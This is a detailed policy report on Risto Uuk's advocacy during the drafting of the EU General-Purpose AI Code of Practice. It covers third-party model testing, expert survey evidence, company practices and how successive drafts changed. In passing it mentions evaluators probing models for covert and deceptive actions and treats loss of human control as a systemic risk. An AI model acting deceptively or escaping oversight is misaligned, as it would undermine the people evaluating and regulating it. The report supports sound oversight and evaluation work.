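# Risto Uuk and the drafting of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

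## What was the Code of Practice, and what part did Risto Uuk play in drafting it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text between September 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from a thousand or more companies, academics, campaign groups and public bodies. Risto Uuk followed that work as Head of European Policy and Research at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from new technologies. He also wrote a newsletter about the Act for tens of thousands of subscribers.

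### The rules behind the Code

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law that would regulate AI according to its use. Software that screens job applicants could face strict obligations, for example, while a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model fits that scheme badly, because the same model can underlie both products and thousands of others. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that FLI and other stakeholders used the public consultation of August 2021 to warn that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He was writing in retrospect, to defend the Act against the charge that ChatGPT took its drafters by surprise, and he does not claim that the warning alone persuaded anyone.

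Legislators took more than two years to agree on a response. According to Uuk, the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately in November 2021, and the French presidency developed a proposal during 2022. The Council accepted some obligations for providers late that year. Parliament added tiered rules for what it called foundation models in June 2023, and negotiators merged the two positions in December 2023.

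The resulting rules have two layers. The first, in Article 53, applies to every provider, the Act's word for a company or other body that develops a model and places it on the EU market. A provider must draw up technical documentation, give the firms that build on its model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the model carries systemic risk.

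Under the Act, systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Uuk's examples are large-scale cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats. Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

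The Act uses training compute as a proxy to identify these models. The European Commission explains that the law currently presumes a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. The threshold for a general-purpose model is a hundred times lower, at 10^23 operations, and the model must also be able to generate language. The lower figure comes from the August 2025 issue of Uuk's newsletter, whose opening lines appear in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

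None of this specifies how an engineer should test a model, or how much testing is enough. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* describes the Act's provisions on this as very high-level, and Article 56 leaves the detail to a code of practice. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, was responsible for organising the drafting. Uuk regards the gap as deliberate and sensible. Legislators who write technical detail into a statute have to amend it whenever the technology changes, whereas the AI Office can have a code revised, and must review this one at least every two years. He also grants that critics have reason to ask whether so much regulation can rely on a voluntary code.

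The Code is voluntary, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider they cover, whether or not it signs. Signatories can cite their adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, while other providers have to prove compliance some other way. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code has separate chapters on transparency and copyright, which address the duties in Article 53, and a Safety and Security chapter, which addresses those in Article 55 and concerns only a small number of companies. Uuk works on the issues covered in the Safety and Security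 chapter.

### How the drafting worked

In July 2024, before drafting began, seven members of the European Parliament wrote to the AI Office asking it to include civil society. They feared that the Commission planned to start with model providers alone, who might then define the rules for themselves. The newsletter reported this, citing POLITICO, in an issue that MyPodcastData lists under 8 July. On 30 July the AI Office opened a call for participants that extended well beyond the providers, and nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals applied.

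The AI Office also ran a public consultation over the summer. Eleven technology industry associations complained that six weeks in midsummer was too little time, and the Office moved the deadline to 18 September. It received almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission. In the first results, model providers and other stakeholders disagreed about how much data companies should disclose and how they should assess risk.

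The kick-off plenary took place online on 30 September 2024. The work then went to four groups. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered identifying and assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and reducing it through governance. So most of the structure concerned the handful of companies with the most advanced models.

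The European Commission records that the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to run the groups and write the text. Under the Commission's original call, participants could speak in the meetings or send written comments within two weeks, and the chairs had to synthesise this input. Providers, as the companies the Code would apply to, also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024. The Commission announced that these workshops would run under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The other participants were to receive high-level minutes. Critics later called this arrangement unequal access.

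Three drafts followed, each with its own round of written comments.

| Version | Published | Written comments due | Days to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | none | none |

The drafting moved quickly for a document of this kind. After the first draft, the four working groups met between 18 and 21 November, the plenary followed on 22 November, and comments closed on 28 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs received 354 written submissions on that draft. The comment window for the second draft was longer, but it ran across Christmas and New Year, and the Commission scheduled the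 working-group meetings for the week in which it closed. For the last round, the chairs planned additional workshops with civil society organisations and with firms that build on other companies' models, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

The AI Office planned to present the finished text at a closing plenary in April 2025, then in May. It missed the 2 May deadline. The Commission had extended the consultations after several stakeholders asked for more time. The final version came out on 10 July, more than two months late according to Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. That was a little over three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate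 compliance.

Official counts of the participants differ. The usual figure during the drafting was about 1,000. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives "over 1,000", but the Commission now reports more than 1,400, along with over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The higher number may include people who joined after the kick-off. On any of these counts, a single organisation made up a very small share of the participants.

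### Uuk's place in it

Uuk represented FLI, one of those stakeholders. Like other participants, he could comment, but he was not one of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs and did not write the text. The chairs could accept or reject his comments.

He brought more background than most. According to *Risto Uuk*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page about him, he earlier did research for the Commission on trustworthy AI and worked at the World Economic Forum, and he sits on the Estonian government's AI advisory board. He is also a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk* describes his subject there as how to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, which is close to the subject argued over longest in the drafting of the Code. FLI, his employer, has a declared interest in the same question. In the description of itself that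 accompanies the audio edition of Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, it gives its purpose as reducing large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies and lists policy engagement among its methods.

Little else about his role is documented. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits him with helping to shape the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, but that claim is about the Act, not the Code. In his July 2026 essay, Uuk uses "we" to describe FLI's intervention in 2021, but about the Code he writes only that nearly a thousand stakeholders took part. Neither the biography nor the essay names his working group, although three of the four would have suited his research, and neither mentions written comments by FLI on any of the first three drafts. FLI may well have sent some, since the process invited them, but it is unclear whether it published any. Without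 such comments, or minutes that name him, nobody can trace any sentence of the final Code to Uuk.

### The newsletter

What he wrote in public during those months is much easier to follow. FLI publishes *The EU AI Act Newsletter* roughly every two weeks, and its archive credits Uuk as the author. Its readership has grown steadily. FLI's website on the Act, on a page that began as a post by Uuk (2021), in *The AI Act*, advertises over 40,000 subscribers, Tech Policy Press lists over 45,000, and his current FLI biography lists over 50,000. FLI also advertises the newsletter as the "go-to resource for EU policymakers", but the subscriber totals do not show how many readers work in the EU institutions. Even the lowest figure is about forty times the number of people who attended the kick-off plenary, so the newsletter let most of its subscribers follow a process they did not take part in.

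Most issues have a section that relays official news on the legislative process and a section of analyses that condenses articles and papers by other people. The drafts of the Code appeared in the first section. Going by the dates in MyPodcastData, issue 66 reported the first draft on 2 December 2024, four days after comments had closed, which was too late to prompt readers to comment. Readers heard of the second draft on 6 January 2025, with nine days left to comment, and of the third on 17 March, with thirteen. Issue 82 covered the final text on 21 July. The newsletter was a digest for people who wanted to keep up, but it could also alert readers to a consultation while it was still open. On 30 April 2025, issue 76 told them about a separate Commission consultation on guidelines for general-purpose models, open to anyone until 22 May.

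The analyses did not all support FLI's position. In December 2024 the newsletter summarised a critique of the first draft by Yacine Jernite and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They mainly objected that the draft's list of systemic risks focused on remote hazards and overlooked more immediate ones, which is nearly the opposite of FLI's concern. A month later the newsletter carried recommendations from academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, including stronger requirements for external assessment. These fit FLI's mission far better. Uuk exercised editorial judgement in choosing what to include, but a summary in the newsletter is weak evidence of his own beliefs.

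This matters most for the accusations against industry. The first analysis in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from May 2025, covers an investigation by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl into large technology companies' influence on the Code. The item opens with "According to", but a few lines later it states without attribution that "Big Tech has successfully weaponised the US government". This sentence paraphrases the investigators, though a hurried reader could take it for Uuk's own view. The next item, drawn from the news outlet Euronews, includes the Commission's reply that all participants had equal opportunities to engage. Uuk does not comment on either item.

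On 20 May 2025 Uuk made an argument of his own, under his own name, in *Fortune* rather than in the newsletter. He wrote the commentary, *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (Uuk and Tamkivi, 2025), with the Estonian entrepreneur Sten Tamkivi. Issue 78 of the newsletter featured it a week later and treated it like anyone else's article, naming both men in the third person and reporting that they "argue" that Europe will become competitive in AI by cutting bureaucracy and not by removing safeguards.

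## Which safety requirements did Uuk defend, and on what evidence?

The requirement Uuk defended hardest was third-party assessment, in which people independent of a company test its most capable models for dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wanted the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties, as it stated in its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). The entry is dated 30 June 2025, ten days before the final text came out.

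After the third draft appeared in March 2025, technology industry bodies complained of "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. The *Fortune* commentary of 20 May answered complaints of this kind.

### The argument in *Fortune*

Large technology companies and their associations were telling the EU that lighter AI rules would promote innovation. Uuk and Tamkivi call this a red herring. They begin by estimating that the safety requirements cover about ten companies worldwide, all very well funded.

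That was a fair estimate at the time. In a statement at the start of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter say they assumed 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with hundreds above it within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find other criteria. Hundreds of models could come from fewer companies, but the premise stays true only if the Commission updates the threshold as the technology advances.

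The article also claims more broadly that the Code as a whole has little to do with European start-ups. That claim is weaker, because the transparency and copyright duties apply to smaller providers too. The App Association, a trade body for app developers, complained that the third draft still sidelined small and medium-sized firms in practice.

The article also argues that companies this rich can afford the requirements, and it calls claims that outside testing would be too burdensome "ludicrous". It does not estimate what the testing would cost.

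Uuk and Tamkivi add that such claims contradict what leading companies had already promised at the 2023 AI summit in Britain, at the 2024 summit in Seoul and to the White House. Those promises were looser than the article implies. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. That November, several companies agreed in Britain to work with governments on testing new models. In Seoul, sixteen companies pledged internal and external red-teaming (adversarial testing) and said they would consider outside evaluators' results where appropriate. Because these commitments were all voluntary, a company that signed them could consistently object to a legal duty, though it could hardly call outside testing unworkable.

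The rest of the article is about what does hold start-ups back. In Estonia, where both men come from, a founder can register a company online in ten minutes for roughly €200. A founder in Belgium pays over €1,000 in notary fees and has to attend meetings in person to open a bank account, which can take weeks. In Greece or Italy, the process can take months. A company that then expands to another country faces new national requirements for hiring, raising capital and serving customers. The two men cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness and the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, who blames shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws and aversion to risk. Tamkivi knows these problems first-hand as a partner at the venture fund Plural and an early executive at Skype.

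They conclude that cutting safeguards would not help European start-ups. That is a reasonable inference. If the safety rules apply to ten giant companies and start-ups are held back by notarial procedures, loosening the rules will not bring Europe many new companies. Draghi's report weakens the case, though, since the article itself says that he lists regulatory complexity among the barriers. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that the safeguards do little economic harm. To show that they make people safer, the article relies on the case for third-party assessment.

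### What an outside assessment involves

The first draft of the Code asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Later versions changed the conditions, but the procedure stayed much the same. A company gives outside specialists access to a model, usually shortly before release. The specialists try to make the model behave dangerously and report what they find.

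How much evaluators find depends on what the company lets them see. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the final Code calls for adequate access, information, time and resources. Access can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it works). An evaluator with only the public version may learn that the model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, but not whether it could explain this without the safeguards.

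Uuk and Tamkivi name three risks that the tests should cover: cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Each requires different specialists. When OpenAI prepared GPT-5 in 2025, SecureBio tested whether it could assist with biological weapons, Pattern Labs simulated attacks on computer networks, and Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive actions, which are relevant to loss of control. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final Code lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation.

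Uuk's own research had covered a much wider range of risks than the article. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) searched three academic databases, screened 1,781 documents and kept 86, from which they drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of such risk. The categories include control, security and warfare, which together cover the three risks in the article, as well as discrimination, environmental damage, the concentration of power, and harms to animals. Uuk and his colleagues hoped to inform the EU's guidance, and the paper is dated 22 November 2024, when the first draft of the Code was open for comment.

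The taxonomy is a poor basis for choosing which risks to test for, because it lists its categories alphabetically and does not assess how plausible any of them is. The search terms included "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk", so the search was bound to find papers on extreme dangers. The paper shows that academics take loss of control seriously enough to write about it, along with a dozen other risks. The choice of three risks in *Fortune* follows the priorities of FLI and the Code more than the taxonomy.

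### What the surveyed experts agreed on

As evidence that outside testing works, the article cites a survey by researchers from Stanford University, KU Leuven, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and FLI. According to the article, between 62% and 87% of experts agreed that third-party assessment helps to reduce systemic risks, and nearly all thought it technically feasible. The article does not give the survey's title, but the institutions and findings match a survey that Uuk himself led, dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft of the Code appeared.

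For the survey, the researchers collected 27 measures from earlier literature and put them to 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN risks, or discrimination and bias. The experts judged how far each measure would reduce systemic risks in four areas and whether it was technically feasible, then chose their preferred combination. Three measures did best: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. Each won agreement from more than 60% of experts in each of the four risk areas, and more than 40% included it in their preferred combination.

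The 62% and the 87% are most likely the lowest and highest results for third-party audits across the four areas. They measure how many experts agreed and don't measure how much risk an audit removes. If all 76 experts had answered for every area, 62% would be 47 people and 87% would be 66. In the area with the least support, nearly four in ten disagreed or were unsure. 62% is still a clear majority, but the article's phrase "strong expert consensus" fits only the upper end. Even with a random sample of 76, the 62% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. This sample was not random, since no register of such experts exists, and people who already favour safety measures may have been more willing to answer.

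The areas also only partly match the article. Biological risk clearly falls within one of them, and cyberattacks fall partly under critical infrastructure. Loss of control has no area of its own, although AI safety specialists took part.

A larger problem is that the survey asked for opinions about measures that hardly anyone had tried at scale. Expert judgement was a reasonable guide in 2024, when there was little other evidence, but it cannot show that audited models cause less harm. It also doesn't settle the dispute over the Code, which was whether outsiders must do the testing or companies may do it themselves. Risk assessment before deployment, which a company can carry out alone, was also among the three leading measures. An expert could endorse both outside audits and risk assessment and, without contradiction, think the company's own assessment sufficient.

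Uuk worked for FLI, which was lobbying for third-party testing. He led the survey that found support for such testing, then cited it in an article calling for it. The article names FLI among the institutions behind the research but does not disclose that Uuk, one of its two authors, led it. His role does not make the numbers wrong, since his co-authors came from several institutions and a biased researcher could not easily have got 76 people to say what they did not believe. But choices about whom to invite and how to word the questions can shift results by more than the 12 percentage points between 62% and half.

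The survey also came from a small community that overlaps with the Code's drafters. Its Stanford co-author, Rishi Bommasani, became a vice-chair, though a note in the survey says the work began before that appointment and was unrelated to it. Markus Anderljung of GovAI reviewed the survey, and Marta Ziosi answered its questions. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists both among the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter. When the Code and the survey favour the same measures, it is partly because some of the same people contributed to both.

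### Had companies already adopted such measures?

Feasibility is easier to check, because companies publish some of what they do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares each measure in the third draft's safety commitments with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, it identifies relevant passages from at least five companies.

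This is good evidence against the charge that the draft as a whole was unworkable, and it comes from companies' own documents rather than experts' hopes. But Stelling and colleagues note that their report does not assess legal compliance. A relevant passage may promise something the company does not yet do, or cover only part of a measure. Even if five companies have a relevant passage on a given point, there are more than a dozen in all, so most may have none.

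The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compares the Code's rules on deciding whether to release a model with the risk frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists no frameworks for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The Code also asks companies to draw out a model's full ability in testing, so that a weak test does not make a dangerous model look safe. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) credits Anthropic with varying how much computation its model could use in cyber tests and giving it five attempts at some CBRN tasks.

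Companies' practices on outside testing varied much more. The table shows what eight companies had each disclosed about one leading model. Some entries are based on the companies' answers to an FLI questionnaire.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest continuous access before release | Limits on the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Not given | Company may review and redact what testers publish |
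| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | Tests ended after broad internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Company staff rated the severity of harms and wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Company may review and redact what testers publish |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A research academy under a Chinese ministry | Not given | The academy's tests covered "general safety issues" |
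| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | – | – |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | – | – |

Five of the eight companies reported some outside testing, which supports Uuk's view that it was feasible. Meta reported none, although Llama was the first model that Uuk and Tamkivi named as needing such tests. Meta may have commissioned some without saying so. No company in the table reported giving outsiders access to a model's activations, so the Code's requirements for depth of access went beyond what companies had shown they did.

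Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), a group of 17 that includes Uuk, argue in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that what providers do cannot alone define the "state of the art" that the Code requires. They propose that the AI Office assess whether each measure is technically feasible, whether its benefits are proportionate to its burden, and whether it is open to independent scrutiny. That seems right, since otherwise companies could lower the standard by doing less. But it also means that advocates of a measure have to show more than that someone has tried it.

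### The case against a duty, and the replies

Microsoft made the most detailed case against compulsory external testing, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The company sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to its lobby register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). The AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lets them choose internal or external testing. Microsoft first argued that a code that removed this choice would go beyond the Act it was meant to explain.

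This is a serious point, and the *Fortune* article does not address it. One reply is that a provider that prefers internal testing need not sign the Code. Microsoft proposed instead to encourage outside assessment before release only if a model poses additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacks the expertise to assess those risks, and the provider can find qualified assessors. The second condition would excuse most companies with the most advanced models, because they tend to employ large safety teams.

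The main reason for wanting outside assessors is conflicts of interest, not a lack of expertise. Soder and Oueslati (2025) base their case on these conflicts in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement from the Berlin think tank interface. Testers have wide discretion over how to test a model, and a company that wants to release it has reason to test it leniently. They cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing, but the first two also weaken the case for outside assessment, because both companies had outside auditors who approved their accounts for years. An assessor whose income depends on the company it assesses may be independent only in name, and Google DeepMind, for one, pays its outside evaluators.

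Microsoft also argued that few outside experts could assess these risks, that the science of evaluation was young, and that nobody had yet established criteria for a valid external test. Uuk and Tamkivi compare AI testing with drug trials and with safety checks in aviation and finance, but those fields have had decades to settle what counts as passing. The survey's finding on technical feasibility does little to answer the objection about scarce experts, because an audit can be technically possible even when everyone qualified to do it is busy.

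Soder and Oueslati propose making third-party assessment the default and exempting a provider only if it finds no qualified assessor within a four-week search. Guaranteed demand would give new evaluation organisations a reason to enter the market, and public grants and an AI Office accreditation scheme would help them grow. But if the provider decides who counts as qualified, a company that doesn't want an outside assessor can search half-heartedly for four weeks and then proceed without one. The proposal therefore depends on accreditation, which the AI Office would have to set up first. It also wouldn't address the immaturity of the tests, except perhaps by funding more people to improve them.

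In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, from February 2025, Microsoft also raised a security objection to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access. It wrote that the usual practice was to admit selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. Each additional person with deep access gives a rival or hostile state another way to learn how a model works. Companies have found ways to manage this risk. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai reported letting outsiders use versions of their models without the usual safety training, and Anthropic's evaluators worked through a remote connection that stored none of their test content. The final Code requires evaluators to follow security and confidentiality protocols.

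Neither side offered a figure for the cost of outside assessments. Soder and Oueslati call the expense minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training a model, which is plausible when a test lasts a few weeks. Microsoft objected less to the expense than to the specialists' time, which it said would go into assessments of doubtful value. Skipping the assessments would also burden start-ups, and the interface paper argues this point better than *Fortune* does. Small European firms build products on models from much larger suppliers, who can refuse to negotiate terms. Without independent results, each of those firms must check the model itself or accept the risk. They benefit only if they can see the results, however, and OpenAI had the final say over which of the evaluators' findings went into its published safety report for GPT-5.

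## Did industry pressure weaken the Code, as Uuk argued?

On 10 July 2025, a few hours before the Commission published the final text, Caroli and Uuk (2025) wrote in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that the Code was already "substantially weakened from previous versions". They also objected that model providers had their own workshops, while civil society "did not benefit from this treatment", though they called the workshops understandable because the companies would have to carry out the rules. Laura Caroli, of the Washington think tank CSIS, had spent ten years advising Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act.

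The article mainly argues against delaying the rules and does not name any provision that became weaker. Its evidence is second-hand, consisting of warnings from EU lawmakers and a coalition of civil society organisations. Comparing the successive drafts is a better test, and it only partly supports the claim that the Code was weakened. The Code became weaker on discrimination and on what companies must publish, but the final text is stronger than the second draft on outside testing, the requirement Uuk defended hardest.

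### When outsiders must test a model

In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the chairs and vice-chairs wanted "sufficient" independent testing before a model's release but did not define "sufficient". The general commitment applied only "as appropriate", and they asked readers when outside assessment might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. The duty was broad but vague, so a company could have argued that almost any outside test satisfied it.

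The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was narrower and clearer. It required outside assessment of a given risk only if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if the provider lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment. The chairs explained that some respondents had wanted a stricter rule and others a purely voluntary one. Providers in particular had feared that compulsory assessment would become a system of official approval before release.

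The argument continued after the third draft. On 20 March, the think tank interface (2025) described mandatory external assessment as still "fiercely contested", and in April Microsoft was asking for it to be optional.

Microsoft did not get its way on outside testing. Under *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies.

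The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. A company releasing its most capable model yet will rarely meet these conditions. But the exemption leaves a gap for less capable models, because any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference, even if no outsider ever tested it, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

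A company is also exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The final duty is narrower in one respect. The second draft had outsiders carry out "relevant parts of risk assessment", which could include identifying and analysing risks, whereas the final Code requires them only to evaluate the model. But a company now has to justify going without outside testing.

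The rules for testing after release also remained strong. The second draft required "secure and non-restrictive access" for outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues replaced this with "adequate free access" for an adequate number of them, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They also may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. A proposed indicator in the second draft had allowed a 60-day notification period.

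### Which risks every company must assess

The first draft listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic:

- offensive cyber capabilities
- CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- the use of models to automate AI research
- persuasion and manipulation, including large-scale disinformation
- large-scale discrimination

The second draft's mandatory list had five risks. The chairs merged automated research into a risk they renamed "loss of human oversight", and they limited manipulation to "large-scale, harmful manipulation", without mentioning disinformation. Large-scale illegal discrimination remained on the list.

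The big change came in March 2025, when the third draft listed risks to democratic processes and to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination only "for potential consideration", as David Meyer reported in *Fortune*. An official summary described them as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". On 25 March, current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They called this reinterpretation of the law "dangerous, undemocratic" and insisted that the most influential providers must assess such risks. Benifei, the first signatory, told the magazine that pressure from the United States might have played a part, but also that a meeting with AI Office experts had left him hopeful of improvement. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, replied that the chairs looked forward to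 engaging further with all stakeholders.

The final Code partly reversed the change. Harmful manipulation is one of its four mandatory risks, and the entry mentions harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights. Discrimination is in an appendix, along with privacy, the environment and the concentration of power, among examples that companies "will draw upon" when they list other possible systemic risks.

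So a company cannot ignore discrimination, as the third draft seemed to allow. But after analysing the risk, the company itself decides whether the risk is systemic. Even if it decides that it is, the standard can be looser than for the four mandatory risks. For those four, a company must define measurable levels of capability and use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. The duty to assess discrimination is therefore stronger than in the third draft but clearly weaker than in the first two.

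Both sides could cite the Act on whether discrimination must be on a mandatory list. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which counts against listing discrimination because a fairly weak model can discriminate too. But the same definition covers harm to "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", which the lawmakers relied on. The text does not settle the question, so the chairs could decide either way.

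### What companies must report and publish

Each version of the Code required companies to produce two main documents: a framework setting out how they manage systemic risks in general, and a report on each model with its test results and safeguards.

Under the first draft, companies would have sent the AI Office each model's report "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", and in particular before release. The second draft moved the deadline to the moment of release and only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier. The chairs said they did this because providers were concerned that earlier submission might suggest they needed the AI Office's approval. Under the final Code, a company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The duty became weaker on timing, because the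 AI Office may now receive the full evidence only when the public is already using the model.

The rules on what the report must contain became more specific. The final Code requires all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Companies may redact the report only where national security law requires it. They must normally update it every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. The rules on reporting serious incidents also became stricter. The first two drafts repeated the Act's phrase "without undue delay", while the final Code sets deadlines for an initial report. A company has two days after it learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach,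 ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

The commitments to inform the public weakened the most. In the first draft, companies committed to publishing their frameworks and model reports, with redactions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. The second draft let them substitute "similar documents (such as model cards or system cards)", the summaries that many companies already release with a new model. The chairs said they had eased the requirement because providers found it overly burdensome and beyond what the Act required. In the final Code, companies publish only "a summarised version" of these documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They do not have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

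This is the clearest weakening in the text. It also makes the stronger rules on outside testing less useful, because researchers and firms that build on these models may see only a summary of the testers' findings.

### What the companies asked for

Two papers in the German parliament's lobby register show what industry wanted after the second draft. One is Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. The other, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is marked confidential and presents the shared views of several unnamed model providers. The papers share some wording, so they are not fully independent.

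In the joint paper, the providers argued mainly that provisions on copyright, transparency, audits and mandatory third-party involvement went beyond the scope of the AI Act. They also argued that repeated reporting would take staff away from safety work, and that giving outsiders deep access to models would create security risks. The legal argument is strongest on publication, because Article 55 obliges companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to publish their risk assessments.

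The table compares eight of the joint paper's requests with the final Code.

| What the providers requested | Does the final Code match? |
|---|---|
| Take large-scale discrimination off the mandatory list | Yes |
| Remove public transparency duties without tangible safety benefits | Largely: companies publish summaries, and only where necessary |
| Assess the company's framework once a year instead of every six months | Yes, unless problems arise sooner |
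| Drop the duty to share testing tools and best practices | Yes: only a statement of principle remains |
| Make outside assessment before release optional | No |
| Limit outsiders to access through an API, which lets them query a model without holding a copy | No: an API is one option among several |
| Stop outside assessors from publishing results | No, for testing after release |
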